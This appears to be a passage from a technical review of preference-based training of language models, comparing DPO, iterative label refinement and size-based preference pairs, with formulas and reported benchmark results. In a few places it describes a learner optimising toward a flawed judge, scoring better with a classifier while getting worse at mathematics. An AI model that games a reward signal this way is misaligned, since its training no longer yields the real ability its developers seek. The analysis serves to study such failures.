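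Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. If a reward model ranks every note correctly but gives them nearly equal scores, the learner gets only a weak training signal. Pukdee and colleagues cite findings that language models learn more effectively from rewards that vary widely.

In DPO the selected responses are both the questions put to judges and the text the learner trains on, and Kim and colleagues conclude that their range and quality affect the final model. A pair can be useful as a question but much less useful as training text, as with the close call between the tactful, long note and the blunt, short one. If tact and brevity matter equally, half of the judges will choose each note. A reward model learns from this split that the weights are equal. A DPO learner that starts out neutral between the notes gets equal pushes in both directions, so on average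 it doesn't change.

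## The view that unreliable comparisons should correct demonstrations

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, propose using a judge's comparisons only to decide which demonstrations stay in the training data, rather than training on the compared pairs. The learner trains by SFT throughout. The method is meant for tasks where people make mistakes both in writing answers and in judging them, such as programming. They also cite ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless but that turned out to contain flaws.

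### The procedure

Iterative label refinement starts from a set of prompts with one demonstration each, some of them wrong. Each round has five steps:

1. Split the dataset into two halves.
2. Train a separate model on each half by SFT.
3. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it did not train on.
4. Show the judge the current demonstration and the model's answer to the same prompt, and ask which is better.
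5. Where the judge prefers the model's answer, put it in place of the demonstration. At most 15 per cent of the dataset may change in one round, so if the judge prefers more answers than that, only the ones it is most confident about go in.

A new learner then trains on the whole revised dataset, starting again from the base model that has had no SFT.

The data is split because models memorize demonstrations. If the demonstration for the drummer prompt is a note threatening her with the police, a model trained on it may well repeat the threat, while a model trained on the other half has to write its own note.

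Ye and colleagues state that the dataset improves as long as the judge picks the better response more than half the time. That is true only if the models' answers are at least as accurate as the demonstrations. Suppose a share $a$ of the demonstrations and a share $b$ of the models' answers are right, with unrelated errors, and the judge chooses correctly with probability $q$ when exactly one of the two is right. Replacing every demonstration that loses then changes the share of right demonstrations by

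$$q\,(1-a)\,b-(1-q)\,a\,(1-b)$$

When 40 per cent of demonstrations and 45 per cent of answers are right, a judge who is right 60 per cent of the time raises accuracy by about 7 points. When 80 per cent of demonstrations and 60 per cent of answers are right, the same judge lowers it by almost 6 points, and would have to be right 73 per cent of the time to do no harm. The procedure therefore works much better on poor demonstrations than on good ones.

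### A test with weak supervisors

To test this, Ye and colleagues needed tasks with known answers and supervisors that were bad at them. They trained a small model on correct demonstrations and had it answer new prompts. Its answers, many of them wrong, became the learner's demonstrations. The judge was a classifier built from the same small model and trained to distinguish correct demonstrations from the output of half-trained versions of that model.

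The learner was always larger than its supervisor. A 2-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion-parameter learner on school mathematics in one setting and, in another, on a mix of ordinary instructions and unsafe requests that the learner should refuse. In the other two settings, the learner had 70 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model supervised it on mathematics, and a 2-billion-parameter model supervised it on writing database queries.

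After SFT on the flawed demonstrations, the learner scored higher than its supervisor in every setting, but well below what it could reach with correct demonstrations. Repeated rounds of DPO on the classifier's labels raised the score little or not at all, and sometimes lowered it. Label refinement did better than DPO in all four settings, but the gains were modest. On mathematics with the smaller learner, accuracy stayed between roughly 35 and 39 per cent for both methods.

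The judge's choices did contribute, since performance fell when Ye and colleagues replaced the same share of demonstrations each round without using the judge. With a perfect judge, the accuracy of the demonstrations approached or passed that of a model trained on correct answers.

They also ran a study in which human workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and 30 seconds to a minute to make each comparison. One worker, asked to explain a random forest (a machine learning method), described an unmapped wood, and another worker later chose a model's correct explanation over it. After two rounds with a 70-billion-parameter learner, label refinement again outperformed DPO. But the results most resembled the simulations with flawed demonstrations and *reliable* comparisons, which suggests that even hurried people could judge these answers fairly well. The study is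 therefore weaker evidence about unreliable comparisons than about flawed demonstrations.

### Why DPO gained little

Ye and colleagues blame the penalty $\beta$, which keeps a DPO learner close to its starting point, the reference model. When they gave DPO a perfect judge, a small $\beta$ worked best because it let the learner move far from that starting point. With the weak classifier, a small $\beta$ made the learner worse at mathematics as it got better at scoring well with the classifier, and only a narrow range of larger values gave any improvement. But larger values also held the learner near its starting point, and it had to move far from there to unlearn the mistakes it had absorbed from its supervisor during SFT.

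Label refinement avoids this dilemma because each learner starts afresh. One round of label refinement moved the learner further from the original SFT model than a round of DPO did, but SFT moves it only towards text in the dataset.

With the perfect judge, DPO improved the learner whether it had started from flawed demonstrations or from only the correct ones, so bad comparisons were a large part of the problem. Some of label refinement's advantage may also come from easier comparisons. It compares a demonstration with another model's answer and skips pairs that reach the same result, whereas DPO compares two samples from one learner, which are more likely to share a mistake. Ye and colleagues tested only DPO and leave open whether reinforcement learning with a separate reward model would fail in the same way.

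### What random errors cost

A judge can be wrong at random or in a consistent way, and random errors do much less damage. Suppose note A would beat note B with probability $p$, and a slip of the pen reverses each label with probability $e$. A then wins with probability

$$\tilde p=(1-e)\,p+e\,(1-p)=(1-2e)\,p+e$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives $\tilde p-\tfrac12=(1-2e)(p-\tfrac12)$. If $e$ is below one half, the note that should win more often still does. At one half the labels contain no information, and above it they favor the wrong note. Geng and colleagues' runs with reversed labels, which made the learner worse, are the case $e=1$.

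The direction survives, but each label contains less information. The Fisher information about the score difference is the squared slope of $\tilde p$, which is $(1-2e)^2p^2(1-p)^2$, divided by the variance of the label, $\tilde p(1-\tilde p)$. Clean labels give $p(1-p)$. The number of noisy comparisons that equal one clean comparison is therefore

$$\frac{\tilde p\,(1-\tilde p)}{(1-2e)^2\,p\,(1-p)}$$

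| Share of labels reversed | Close call ($p=0.5$) | Clear case ($p=0.9$) | Near certainty ($p=0.99$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 2.6 | 15 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 5.9 | 46 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 16 | 134 |
| 40% | 25 | 68 | 607 |

Reversed labels do the most harm when one note is clearly better, because the worse note's occasional wins show how large the difference is. If the better note would win with probability $p=0.9$ without errors, and 20 per cent of labels are reversed, the worse note wins 26 times in 100, and 18 of those wins are labelling errors. It is still easier to tell which note is better when the difference is clear.

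Random errors also shrink the fitted scores. A Bradley-Terry fit that ignores the 20 per cent error rate estimates a score difference of 2.2 as 1.05 and a difference of 4.6 as 1.35. The estimate cannot exceed 1.39, however large the true difference.

A developer who knows $e$ can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{robust}}=\frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w,y_l)-e\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2e}$$

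where the second term is the loss with the label reversed. At $e=0.2$ the weights are 1.33 and −0.33. Averaged over the slips, this equals the loss on clean labels. It removes the shrinkage but cannot restore the lost information, and the small denominator makes individual updates more erratic as $e$ nears one half.

Experiments with deliberately reversed labels are consistent with this. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), plain DPO's win rate on a dialogue dataset, averaged over ten runs, fell from 84.5 per cent with the original labels to 81.8 with 20 per cent reversed and 79.6 with 40 per cent reversed. On UltraFeedback it fell from 60.3 to 58.3 and 55.5. The corrected loss did no better than plain DPO. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) reports larger drops. Across its four settings, DPO learners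 trained on the original labels beat their SFT versions in 72 to 85 per cent of comparisons, and those trained with 40 per cent of labels reversed did so in 55 to 70 per cent. These reversals added to whatever errors the datasets already had, but every learner still ended up better than it began.

Methods that can still learn from data with reversed labels may perform worse because of them. In *TLRS-DPO* (2026), reversing 20 per cent of labels lowered DPO's performance on AlpacaEval 2 by 8.7 per cent. *CompassDPO* (2026) tested methods on safety data with up to 30 per cent of labels reversed and found that every method performed worse and that plain DPO was highly sensitive to the reversals. For comparisons between nearly equal options, a dataset with 20 per cent of its labels reversed at random is about as informative as a clean one 36 per cent of its size.

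### Errors that follow a pattern

Now suppose a judge mistakes sarcasm for warmth. One pair in five sets a sarcastic note to the drummer against a sincere one, and he always picks the sarcastic note but makes no other mistakes. His overall error rate is 20 per cent, the same as in the random case, but on the pairs with sarcasm it is 100 per cent, so the factor $1-2e$ is −1 there. The learner might still be uncertain whether sarcasm is good after ten such labels, but after ten thousand it will be confident that it is. Adding four judges who make the same mistake and taking a majority vote would produce the same labels.

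*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares the two kinds of error on a 2.8-billion-parameter model by reversing labels either at random or according to response length. Once the length-based errors reached 20 per cent, Dr.DPO, which is designed for noisy labels, did worse than plain DPO. Under random errors, Dr.DPO beat DPO in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* and was the strongest existing method in *CompassDPO*. Dr.DPO probably does worse with patterned errors because it discounts labels that look like noise, including correct labels that contradict a strong pattern.

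Ye and colleagues expected their weak supervisors to make errors of this kind, through faulty reasoning rather than chance. The classifier was also built from the model that wrote the demonstrations, so it may have failed to detect that model's mistakes.

### How often judges agree

Researchers usually measure how reliable labels are by how often labelers agree. InstructGPT's labelers agreed 72.6 per cent of the time in 2022, which corresponds to an error rate of about 16 per cent if their errors were independent. For AI judges, Geng and colleagues quote a 2023 estimate that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators in about 65 per cent of cases. If those annotators were wrong as often as InstructGPT's labelers, and GPT-4's errors were unrelated to theirs, GPT-4 would have been wrong about 28 per cent of the time. This figure is rough because the two agreement rates come from different tasks, and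 newer judges are probably better. The two judges that He and colleagues compared in 2025 scored 84 and 94 per cent on RewardBench, although the benchmark has clearer answers than most requests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most real error rates between 5 and 20 per cent.

None of these rates distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. If two judges both mistake sarcasm for warmth, they agree perfectly even though both are wrong. Judges can also disagree without either being mistaken, as they often do when they weigh tact and brevity differently.

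A judge's reliability also varies from pair to pair, which its average doesn't show. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, training on only a weak model's most confident labels gave better results than training on the full set of human labels. The model is probably most confident about pairs with a clear difference, so the improvement may come as much from which pairs were kept as from who labeled them.

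### Changing a fifth of the labels

Geng and colleagues tested how much their labels mattered by having GPT-4o relabel the Qwen pairs, in which they had always counted the 3B model's response as better. GPT-4o agreed with the original labels on 80.5 per cent of pairs, so it would have reversed around 52,000 of the 265,000 comparisons. But the learner's average over 11 benchmarks was almost the same, at 63.4 with the original labels and 62.9 with GPT-4o's.

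Individual scores differed more. The learner trained on GPT-4o's labels scored higher than the one trained under the size rule on TruthfulQA (62.4 versus 57.7) but lower on MATH (40.6 versus 42.6). It also did worse on AlpacaEval 2, apparently because it wrote longer answers, which that benchmark penalizes.

The result supports the claim that a learner does not need a strong judge. It does not show that 52,000 wrong labels are harmless, because nobody knows which label was right when the two differed. GPT-4o may have been wrong in many of those cases, and in others the responses may have been about equally good.

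### Checking the size rule against known answers

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, checked the size rule against correct answers. They trained Qwen3-8B on pairs of responses from several families of smaller models, all worse than Qwen3-8B at the task. One set of pairs was for school mathematics problems, and the other was for questions that require several searches of Wikipedia. They could check a pair only if exactly one of its two final answers was right.

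| Larger over smaller model | Task | Accuracy gap between the two (points) | Pairs that could be checked (%) | Labels right among these (%) | Learner's average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B over 1.5B | Reasoning | 7.7 | 23.6 | 66.3 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3 4B over 1.7B | Reasoning | 6.8 | 20.3 | 66.8 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | Reasoning | 6.3 | 18.8 | 66.7 | 0.8 |
| Search-R1 7B over 3B | Search | 16.3 | 21.3 | 88.2 | 3.0 |
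| Qwen3 4B over 1.7B | Search | 15.0 | 19.2 | 89.0 | 2.2 |
| AceSearcher 7B over 3B | Search | 14.4 | 20.8 | 84.5 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | Search | 13.8 | 17.6 | 89.1 | 0.2 |

All seven datasets improved the learner, even those in which a third of the checkable labels were wrong. This is what we would expect from Geng and colleagues' proof. In the example where one teacher is 70 per cent accurate and the other is 60 per cent accurate, if their errors are unrelated, the better teacher is wrong in 39 per cent of their disagreements, yet the learner still moves in a useful direction.

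The least accurate labels went with the largest gain and the most accurate with the smallest. Within each task, the gains rose with the accuracy gap between the two models, though three or four points are very few to base a trend on.

More than three quarters of the pairs could not be checked, mostly because both answers were wrong. One wrong answer may still contain better reasoning or searches than the other, but nobody measured how often the size rule ranked these pairs correctly.

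The search results also reflect comparison less purely than the reasoning results do. DPO damaged the learner's formatting on the search task, so Sun and colleagues used ORPO, which adds imitation of the chosen response. They also removed badly formatted responses from the chosen side only, which made the labels reliable at least about formatting. But imitation alone can't explain the gains, because SFT on the responses from Qwen3 4B left the learner worse than before training.

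Even with accurate labels, training made the learner verify what it had found much less often. On a sample of 500 search questions, it did so in 57 per cent of its attempts before training on the Search-R1 pairs and in 5 per cent afterwards, although it adapted its searches to earlier results far more often after training. The labels identified the correct final answer in 88 per cent of the checkable pairs, but the learner also picked up a habit associated with correct answers.

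Sun and colleagues reduced this problem by training a small set of additional weights on each family's pairs and then merging the sets. With the Search-R1 and Qwen3 weights merged, the learner verified its findings in 61 per cent of attempts. Merging the weights from all the families raised its average by 6.8 points on reasoning and 7.3 on search, more than any single family did. Training on all the pairs mixed together raised these averages less than the best single family did. Sun and colleagues think the merged weights combine complementary skills. Averaging may also dilute faults that only one family has.

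Training on pairs from one further family, the 7B and 3B versions of ZeroSearch, lowered the learner's score by 1.3 points. ZeroSearch is a search model trained on simulated search results. Sun and colleagues suspect that the two versions were trained at different levels of difficulty and diverged in ways unrelated to quality. They did not report how often the size rule was right for these pairs, so wrong labels may or may not explain the drop.

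### When comparisons withstand error

Comparisons withstand scattered, random errors better than demonstrations do. If a supervisor makes scattered mistakes in 30 per cent of his sums, an imitator that matches his demonstrations exactly will make mistakes just as often. More demonstrations don't help, though the imitator can do better by always giving the answer it finds most probable. If 30 per cent of comparison labels are reversed at random, the comparisons still favour the right answers. When the options are nearly equal, about six times as many comparisons will make up for the noise.

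When errors follow a pattern, the advantage can reverse. If a fifth of the notes a learner imitates are sarcastic, about a fifth of its own notes will be too, whereas a learner trained to prefer sarcasm may write only sarcastic notes. The learner that preferred three headings to two similarly went on to write 81 headings.

This helps to explain why DPO worked for Geng and colleagues and failed for Ye and colleagues, even though both used weak supervision. The size rule ignores the content of the responses, so a persuasive wrong answer cannot affect its labels. It errs only when the smaller model happens to do better, or when the larger one is consistently worse at something, as with jailbreaks. Ye and colleagues' classifier used the content of the responses, and the learner wrote new ones in every round, which gave it repeated chances to find mistakes that the classifier favored.

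Under label refinement, a judge who mistakes sarcasm for warmth will still replace sincere demonstrations with sarcastic ones. But the judge can do this only where a model has written a sarcastic note, and for at most 15 per cent of the dataset in a round, so a developer who reads the replacements has a chance to notice.

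## Whether a model can surpass the chosen response

Pan and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect a model trained with DPO to write much better responses than the chosen ones, but Geng and colleagues based their hypothesis on that expectation. Both teams trained the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu model. The formula for the distribution that minimizes the DPO loss allows either outcome.

To surpass the chosen responses, a model has to write better responses on average after training, but none of its responses has to be better than the best chosen one.

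### One formula, two answers

Suppose only three notes to the drummer are possible: a good one, a medium one and a bad one. The learner originally writes the good note half the time. One generator supplies all the chosen notes, and it writes the good note less often than the learner does. An even worse generator supplies all the rejected notes. DPO, trained to its minimum, multiplies the learner's original probability for each note by $(\text{frequency among chosen notes} / \text{frequency among rejected notes})^{1/\beta}$, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The numbers are illustrative, and $\beta$ is 1.

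| | Good | Medium | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner before training (the reference model) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Generator of the chosen notes | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Generator of the rejected notes | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Ratio of chosen to rejected | 3 | 1.33 | 0.5 |
| Learner's probability times the ratio | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Learner after DPO | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

After training, the learner writes the good note three quarters of the time, which is more often than it did before and more often than either generator does. SFT on the chosen notes would have lowered the learner's share of good notes to 30 per cent. If the chosen generator's note is always labelled as better, the label is right in only 51 per cent of pairs and wrong in 16 per cent, and the two notes are equally good in the remaining 33 per cent.

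If the chosen notes stay the same but the learner now writes the rejected ones, training makes good notes rarer. The learner writes the good note more often than the chosen generator does, so it appears more often among the rejected notes than among the chosen ones. The ratios become 0.6, 1.33 and 1.5, and the learner ends up at 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, exactly matching the chosen generator. Pan and colleagues base their claim that the chosen responses limit DPO on this case.

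A smaller $\beta$ raises the ratios to a higher power, which strengthens whatever effect they have.

| $\beta$ | Share of good notes if the weaker generator writes the rejected ones | Share of good notes if the learner writes the rejected ones |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 |

So the learner copies the chosen generator exactly only when $\beta$ is 1. At 0.1, the value in Pan and colleagues' experiments, the formula gives a learner that writes the bad note 68 per cent of the time, much more often than the chosen generator does. Real training stops long before that point, but it moves the learner in the same direction.

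A short calculation shows when a smaller $\beta$ helps. Write $t$ for $1/\beta$, $\pi_t$ for the learner that the formula gives, $\mu(y)$ for the quality of note $y$, and $s(y)$ for the logarithm of its ratio. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\big[\mu(y)\big] = \mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_t}\big(\mu(y),\,s(y)\big)$$

Lowering $\beta$ therefore improves the learner as long as the better notes among those it currently writes tend to have higher ratios. A quality gap between the two generators doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the chosen generator writes good, medium and bad notes with frequencies 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, while the rejected generator writes them with frequencies 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The chosen notes are clearly better on average, but the medium note has the highest ratio, 3, compared with 2 for the good one. At $\beta = 1$ the learner still improves, mostly because the bad note's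 share falls from 0.20 to 0.03. At $\beta = 0.1$ it writes the medium note 97 per cent of the time. If the notes are worth 2, 1 and 0 points, its average drops from 1.3 before training to 1.03, close to the chosen notes' average of 1.0. The limit that Pan and colleagues describe therefore applies again, even though a weaker model wrote the rejected notes.

In all these cases the learner could already write the good note before training. The formula shows how DPO can make a learner produce its best responses more often, which is enough to surpass a mediocre chosen response. Whether DPO can also teach a learner to write something it has never written depends on how the network generalizes.

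### When the chosen responses are the learner's own

A learner that copies the chosen generator does so because its own responses are the rejected ones. In *Differential Information*, Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite arrangement, in which the chosen responses come from the learner, and asked where the rejected ones should come from. Developers often create this arrangement by running SFT on the chosen responses before DPO, which makes the learner's own responses resemble them.

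Their answer uses what they call the differential information distribution. Imagine a test that passes 90 per cent of good notes, 40 per cent of medium ones and 15 per cent of bad ones. If the learner in the example threw away every note that failed, the notes left over would be good, medium and bad in the proportions 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, the same as after DPO. The test therefore contains all the information needed to turn the old learner into the new one. Its verdict depends on the note alone, whoever wrote it. For a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and a target $\pi^*$, Won and colleagues define the distribution as

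$$q(y) = \frac{\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\sum_{y'}\pi^*(y')/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}$$

which for the three notes gives 0.62, 0.28 and 0.10. These are the test's pass rates, rescaled to add up to 1.

They then prove that if the learner writes the chosen responses, DPO reaches the target when the rejected responses come from

$$\pi_l(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right)^{\beta}$$

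The same expression follows from Pan and colleagues' formula if one sets the chosen distribution equal to the reference model and solves for the rejected one. It is easier to read in logarithms:

$$\log\pi^*(y)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\big(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)-\log\pi_l(y)\big)+\text{constant}$$

DPO moves the learner further along the direction from the rejected generator to the learner, by $1/\beta$ times the distance between them. For DPO to reach the target frequencies of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 with $\beta = 1$, the rejected generator must write the three notes with frequencies 0.21, 0.28 and 0.51, which puts it as far behind the learner as the target is ahead. With $\beta = 0.1$, it must write them with frequencies 0.47, 0.31 and 0.22, which makes it only slightly worse than the learner.

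Won and colleagues offer this as a way to settle a disagreement over whether rejected responses should be much worse than the chosen ones or only slightly worse. On their account, the rejected responses have to differ from the learner's in the direction opposite to the change the developer wants. The right size of that difference depends on $\beta$ and on how much the learner has to change, so neither closeness nor contrast is good in itself.

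The expression explains what happens when Geng and colleagues train Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model from the same family. DPO exaggerates every existing difference between the two models, so the 8B model gets better if most of those differences are improvements. It gained only 0.4 points, which suggests that only some of them were, or that training changed the model only slightly. The expression can't be used as a recipe, though, because anyone who knew the target distribution wouldn't need comparisons.

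Won and colleagues tested the theory on small artificial distributions, deriving the rejected distribution from a known target and training on the resulting pairs. DPO came closer to the target than four other preference losses, including SimPO and ORPO. Since the theory generated the data, this confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that real datasets have the required form. Their evidence from real data is indirect. On two instruction datasets, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored higher with ordinary DPO than with a version that left out the reference model, as one would expect if the labels describe how the learner should change rather than the final behavior it should have.

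They also looked at how spread out the differential information is, which affects whether a learner should end up near the chosen responses. If the information covers many qualities, they argue, learning it takes probability away from the responses that the learner favoured, which often include the chosen ones. That could explain why chosen responses often become less likely during DPO. They then compared DPO with a variant that forces the chosen responses to become more likely. The variant usually did worse on open-ended requests. After training on one dataset, it won 24 per cent of comparisons on Arena-Hard, while DPO won between 25 and 30 per cent depending on $\beta$. The variant did better on eight tests of knowledge and reasoning with fixed answers. A learner may therefore do best by staying close to the chosen responses on facts and moving past them on style and judgement, though two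 datasets and two base models are limited evidence for a general rule.

### Better and better chosen responses

Geng and colleagues tested the importance of the chosen response directly. They took seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and made a dataset from every pairing, always with the larger model's response as the chosen one. This gave 21 datasets, with chosen responses from six of the models. For each of those six, they reported the dataset that worked best with DPO and compared it with SFT on the same model's responses. Training started from the Tülu model after SFT, and the score was again the average over 11 benchmarks.

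SFT improved the learner only when the generator was stronger, and the gain grew steadily with the generator's strength. DPO improved the learner with all six generators. Its gain was smaller with the 1.5B generator, which is 11 points worse than the learner, but nearly the same with every generator from 3B up. The 3B generator is about as good as the learner, so better chosen responses helped up to the learner's own level and hardly at all beyond it. DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model beat SFT on responses from the 72B model.

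Reporting the best dataset for each generator favours the large models, because the 72B model had six possible partners, and so six chances at a good result, while the 1.5B model had one. That advantage makes the flat stretch more convincing. The comparison with SFT is less fair. The learner had already had SFT on responses from people and from GPT-4o, so another round may have had little to add, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge.

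Two of the datasets with chosen responses from the 72B model made the learner worse than no preference training. Their rejected responses came from the 32B and 14B models, which are also much better than the learner. The probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the learner was unlearning good behaviour. A developer who looked only at the chosen responses would have ranked these two datasets among the best of the 21.

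AlpacaEval 2, the main measure of Pan and colleagues, bears even more directly on the dispute than the 11-benchmark average. The Qwen 3B model scores 17.8 on it. The learner scored 12.2 before training and 36.1 after DPO on pairs in which the Qwen model wrote every chosen response, twice that model's score. When Pan and colleagues trained the same starting model on their best responses paired with their worst, it scored 36.5. The two results aren't strictly comparable, since Geng and colleagues trained on about six times as many pairs, but they show that a learner can reach a similar score without the better chosen responses.

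### Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI used size-based pairs to train a full-scale model at the end of 2025. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models, including Olmo 3 Think, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Geng and several of his co-authors belong to the team, so this larger trial is not an independent check.

For the preference stage, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones, both with written reasoning. The team trained a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on these pairs and, for comparison, trained the same version with SFT on the chosen responses alone. AIME is a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

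| | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (chosen) | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Learner before | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| Learner after SFT on the chosen responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| Learner after DPO | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

SFT, which imitates the chosen responses, lowered all ten scores, while DPO raised seven of them. This suggests that DPO is not mostly imitation.

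But it doesn't show a learner surpassing its chosen responses. Qwen3 32B is much stronger than the learner, which outscored it after DPO on only one benchmark, a programming test, by 0.6 points. These numbers are consistent with the chosen responses limiting how good the learner can get.

The harm from copying a stronger model is also odd, because SFT on a stronger generator's responses always helped in Geng and colleagues' sweep. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that the responses were weaker than the learner's earlier training data. That data consisted of about 2.3 million examples, many with answers that a program had checked, while the team filtered the new chosen responses only for topic and for mentions of other developers' models. A generator's benchmark score is evidently only a rough guide to whether its responses are better than the learner's own.

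The drop on IFEval is a problem for the view that a quality gap is enough. Qwen3 32B follows instructions 25 points better than Qwen3 0.6B, and better than the learner did, yet the learner got worse at following them. The finished 7B and 32B versions of Olmo 3 Think also lost between one and two points on IFEval at this stage.

The team then ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning starting from the SFT model and from the DPO model. The rewards came from programs that check answers and, for open-ended requests, from a judge model.

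| Training | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

Starting from the DPO model gave a better final result on eight of the ten benchmarks. On the other two, the difference was half a point or less, and each figure comes from a single run. Reinforcement learning also more than reversed the drop in the IFEval score, raising it from 75.9 to 82.3, so a later stage can restore a skill that the preference data weakened if it trains that skill.

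Ettinger and colleagues also checked whether DPO had merely made the learner more consistent. They let each model try the AIME problems up to 32 times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. A learner that only produced its existing good answers more often would score higher with one attempt but gain little with 32. The DPO model stayed ahead of the SFT model even with many attempts, which suggests that it had learned to solve problems that had been nearly out of its reach. This doesn't happen in the three-note example, where every note was already within the learner's reach. But Qwen3 32B, which generated the chosen responses, scores higher on AIME than the learner did, so the new solutions may come from those responses. The check would be better evidence on whether a learner can surpass the chosen responses if their generator had been weaker than the learner.

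Olmo 3 also has Instruct versions, which answer without writing out their reasoning. For these, the team combined size-based pairs with pairs that a judge model picked from many models' responses, and reports that each kind of pair added something the other didn't. With the combined data, DPO raised the 7B version's score from 65.1 to 79.6 on MATH and from 21.8 to 43.3 on AlpacaEval 2. The Think models used only size-based pairs, partly because few open models at the time published their reasoning, so a judge had no large pool of responses to pick from.

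### Smaller gains on weaker learners

Size-based pairs did much worse in a later study by other researchers. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) started with the preference data of OLMo 2 1B, in which a judge had ranked responses from many models. They kept the prompts but replaced all the responses with those of two Qwen3 models, then trained seven learners with DPO on both versions.

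| Learner | Average before | Change with the original data | Change with Qwen3 4B over 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 40.2 | +3.2 | +0.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 45.4 | +3.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 36.0 | +2.6 | −1.0 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 44.5 | +1.1 | −3.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 43.9 | +0.5 | −0.7 |
| Aya 23 8B | 37.5 | +1.8 | +0.8 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 38.8 | +4.8 | +0.5 |

The averages cover seven benchmarks, or four for OLMo 2 1B. Three of the seven learners got worse with the size-based pairs, and every one of them did better with the original data.

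Four other pairs of generators, tried on five of the learners, did slightly better on average but stayed well below the original data. One pair used Gemma 2 27B for the chosen responses and Gemma 2 9B for the rejected ones, both far stronger than the learners. On three benchmarks the 27B model averages 79, compared with 44 for Mistral 7B. Four learners gained between 0.3 and 0.8 points from this pair, and OLMo 2 1B lost 0.5. The learners gained little or nothing even though the chosen responses were excellent and the rejected ones were worse, a result that neither the quality of the chosen response nor the existence of a gap would predict.

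Curci and colleagues attribute the weaker results from size-based pairs to consistent differences in style between the two fixed generators, which let a learner tell chosen from rejected responses by style rather than quality. The original data differs from theirs in having both a judge and many generators, so these results don't show which of the two explains its advantage. Training on size-based pairs was also more sensitive to the learning rate. Higher rates often made the results much worse, sometimes leaving the learner below its starting score, so the team extended its search to lower ones.

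### Why the studies disagree

Much of the dispute depends on who wrote the rejected responses. Pan and colleagues argue that DPO is close to imitation for a case where the learner writes them, and the formula then implies their claim at $\beta = 1$. Geng and colleagues report a learner that surpasses its chosen responses when a weaker model writes the rejected ones, so neither result refutes the other. In Pan and colleagues' graded datasets, the rejected responses come from several sources, so the theory makes no clear prediction there.

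How much the learner gains also depends on how good it already is relative to the chosen responses. A learner far below them can improve by copying them, and better responses then give it more to copy. Once it has caught up, it can learn only from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses. Pan and colleagues' learner had a lot to gain from copying the best responses, while Geng and colleagues' mostly didn't. The curve in the sweep levels off about where this account predicts.

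The choice of benchmark then exaggerates the difference. Pan and colleagues rely mainly on AlpacaEval 2. In the UltraFeedback experiments, improving the chosen responses helped far more on that benchmark than on school mathematics or IFEval. Geng and colleagues average over 11 benchmarks, ten of which have answers a program can check. Even so, AlpacaEval 2 accounts for more than a third of the total gain from their Qwen pairs. Without it, the average gain from those pairs falls from 6.2 points to about 4.4. The original Tülu 3 data gives about 4.3 on the same ten benchmarks, so the two datasets remain about equal.

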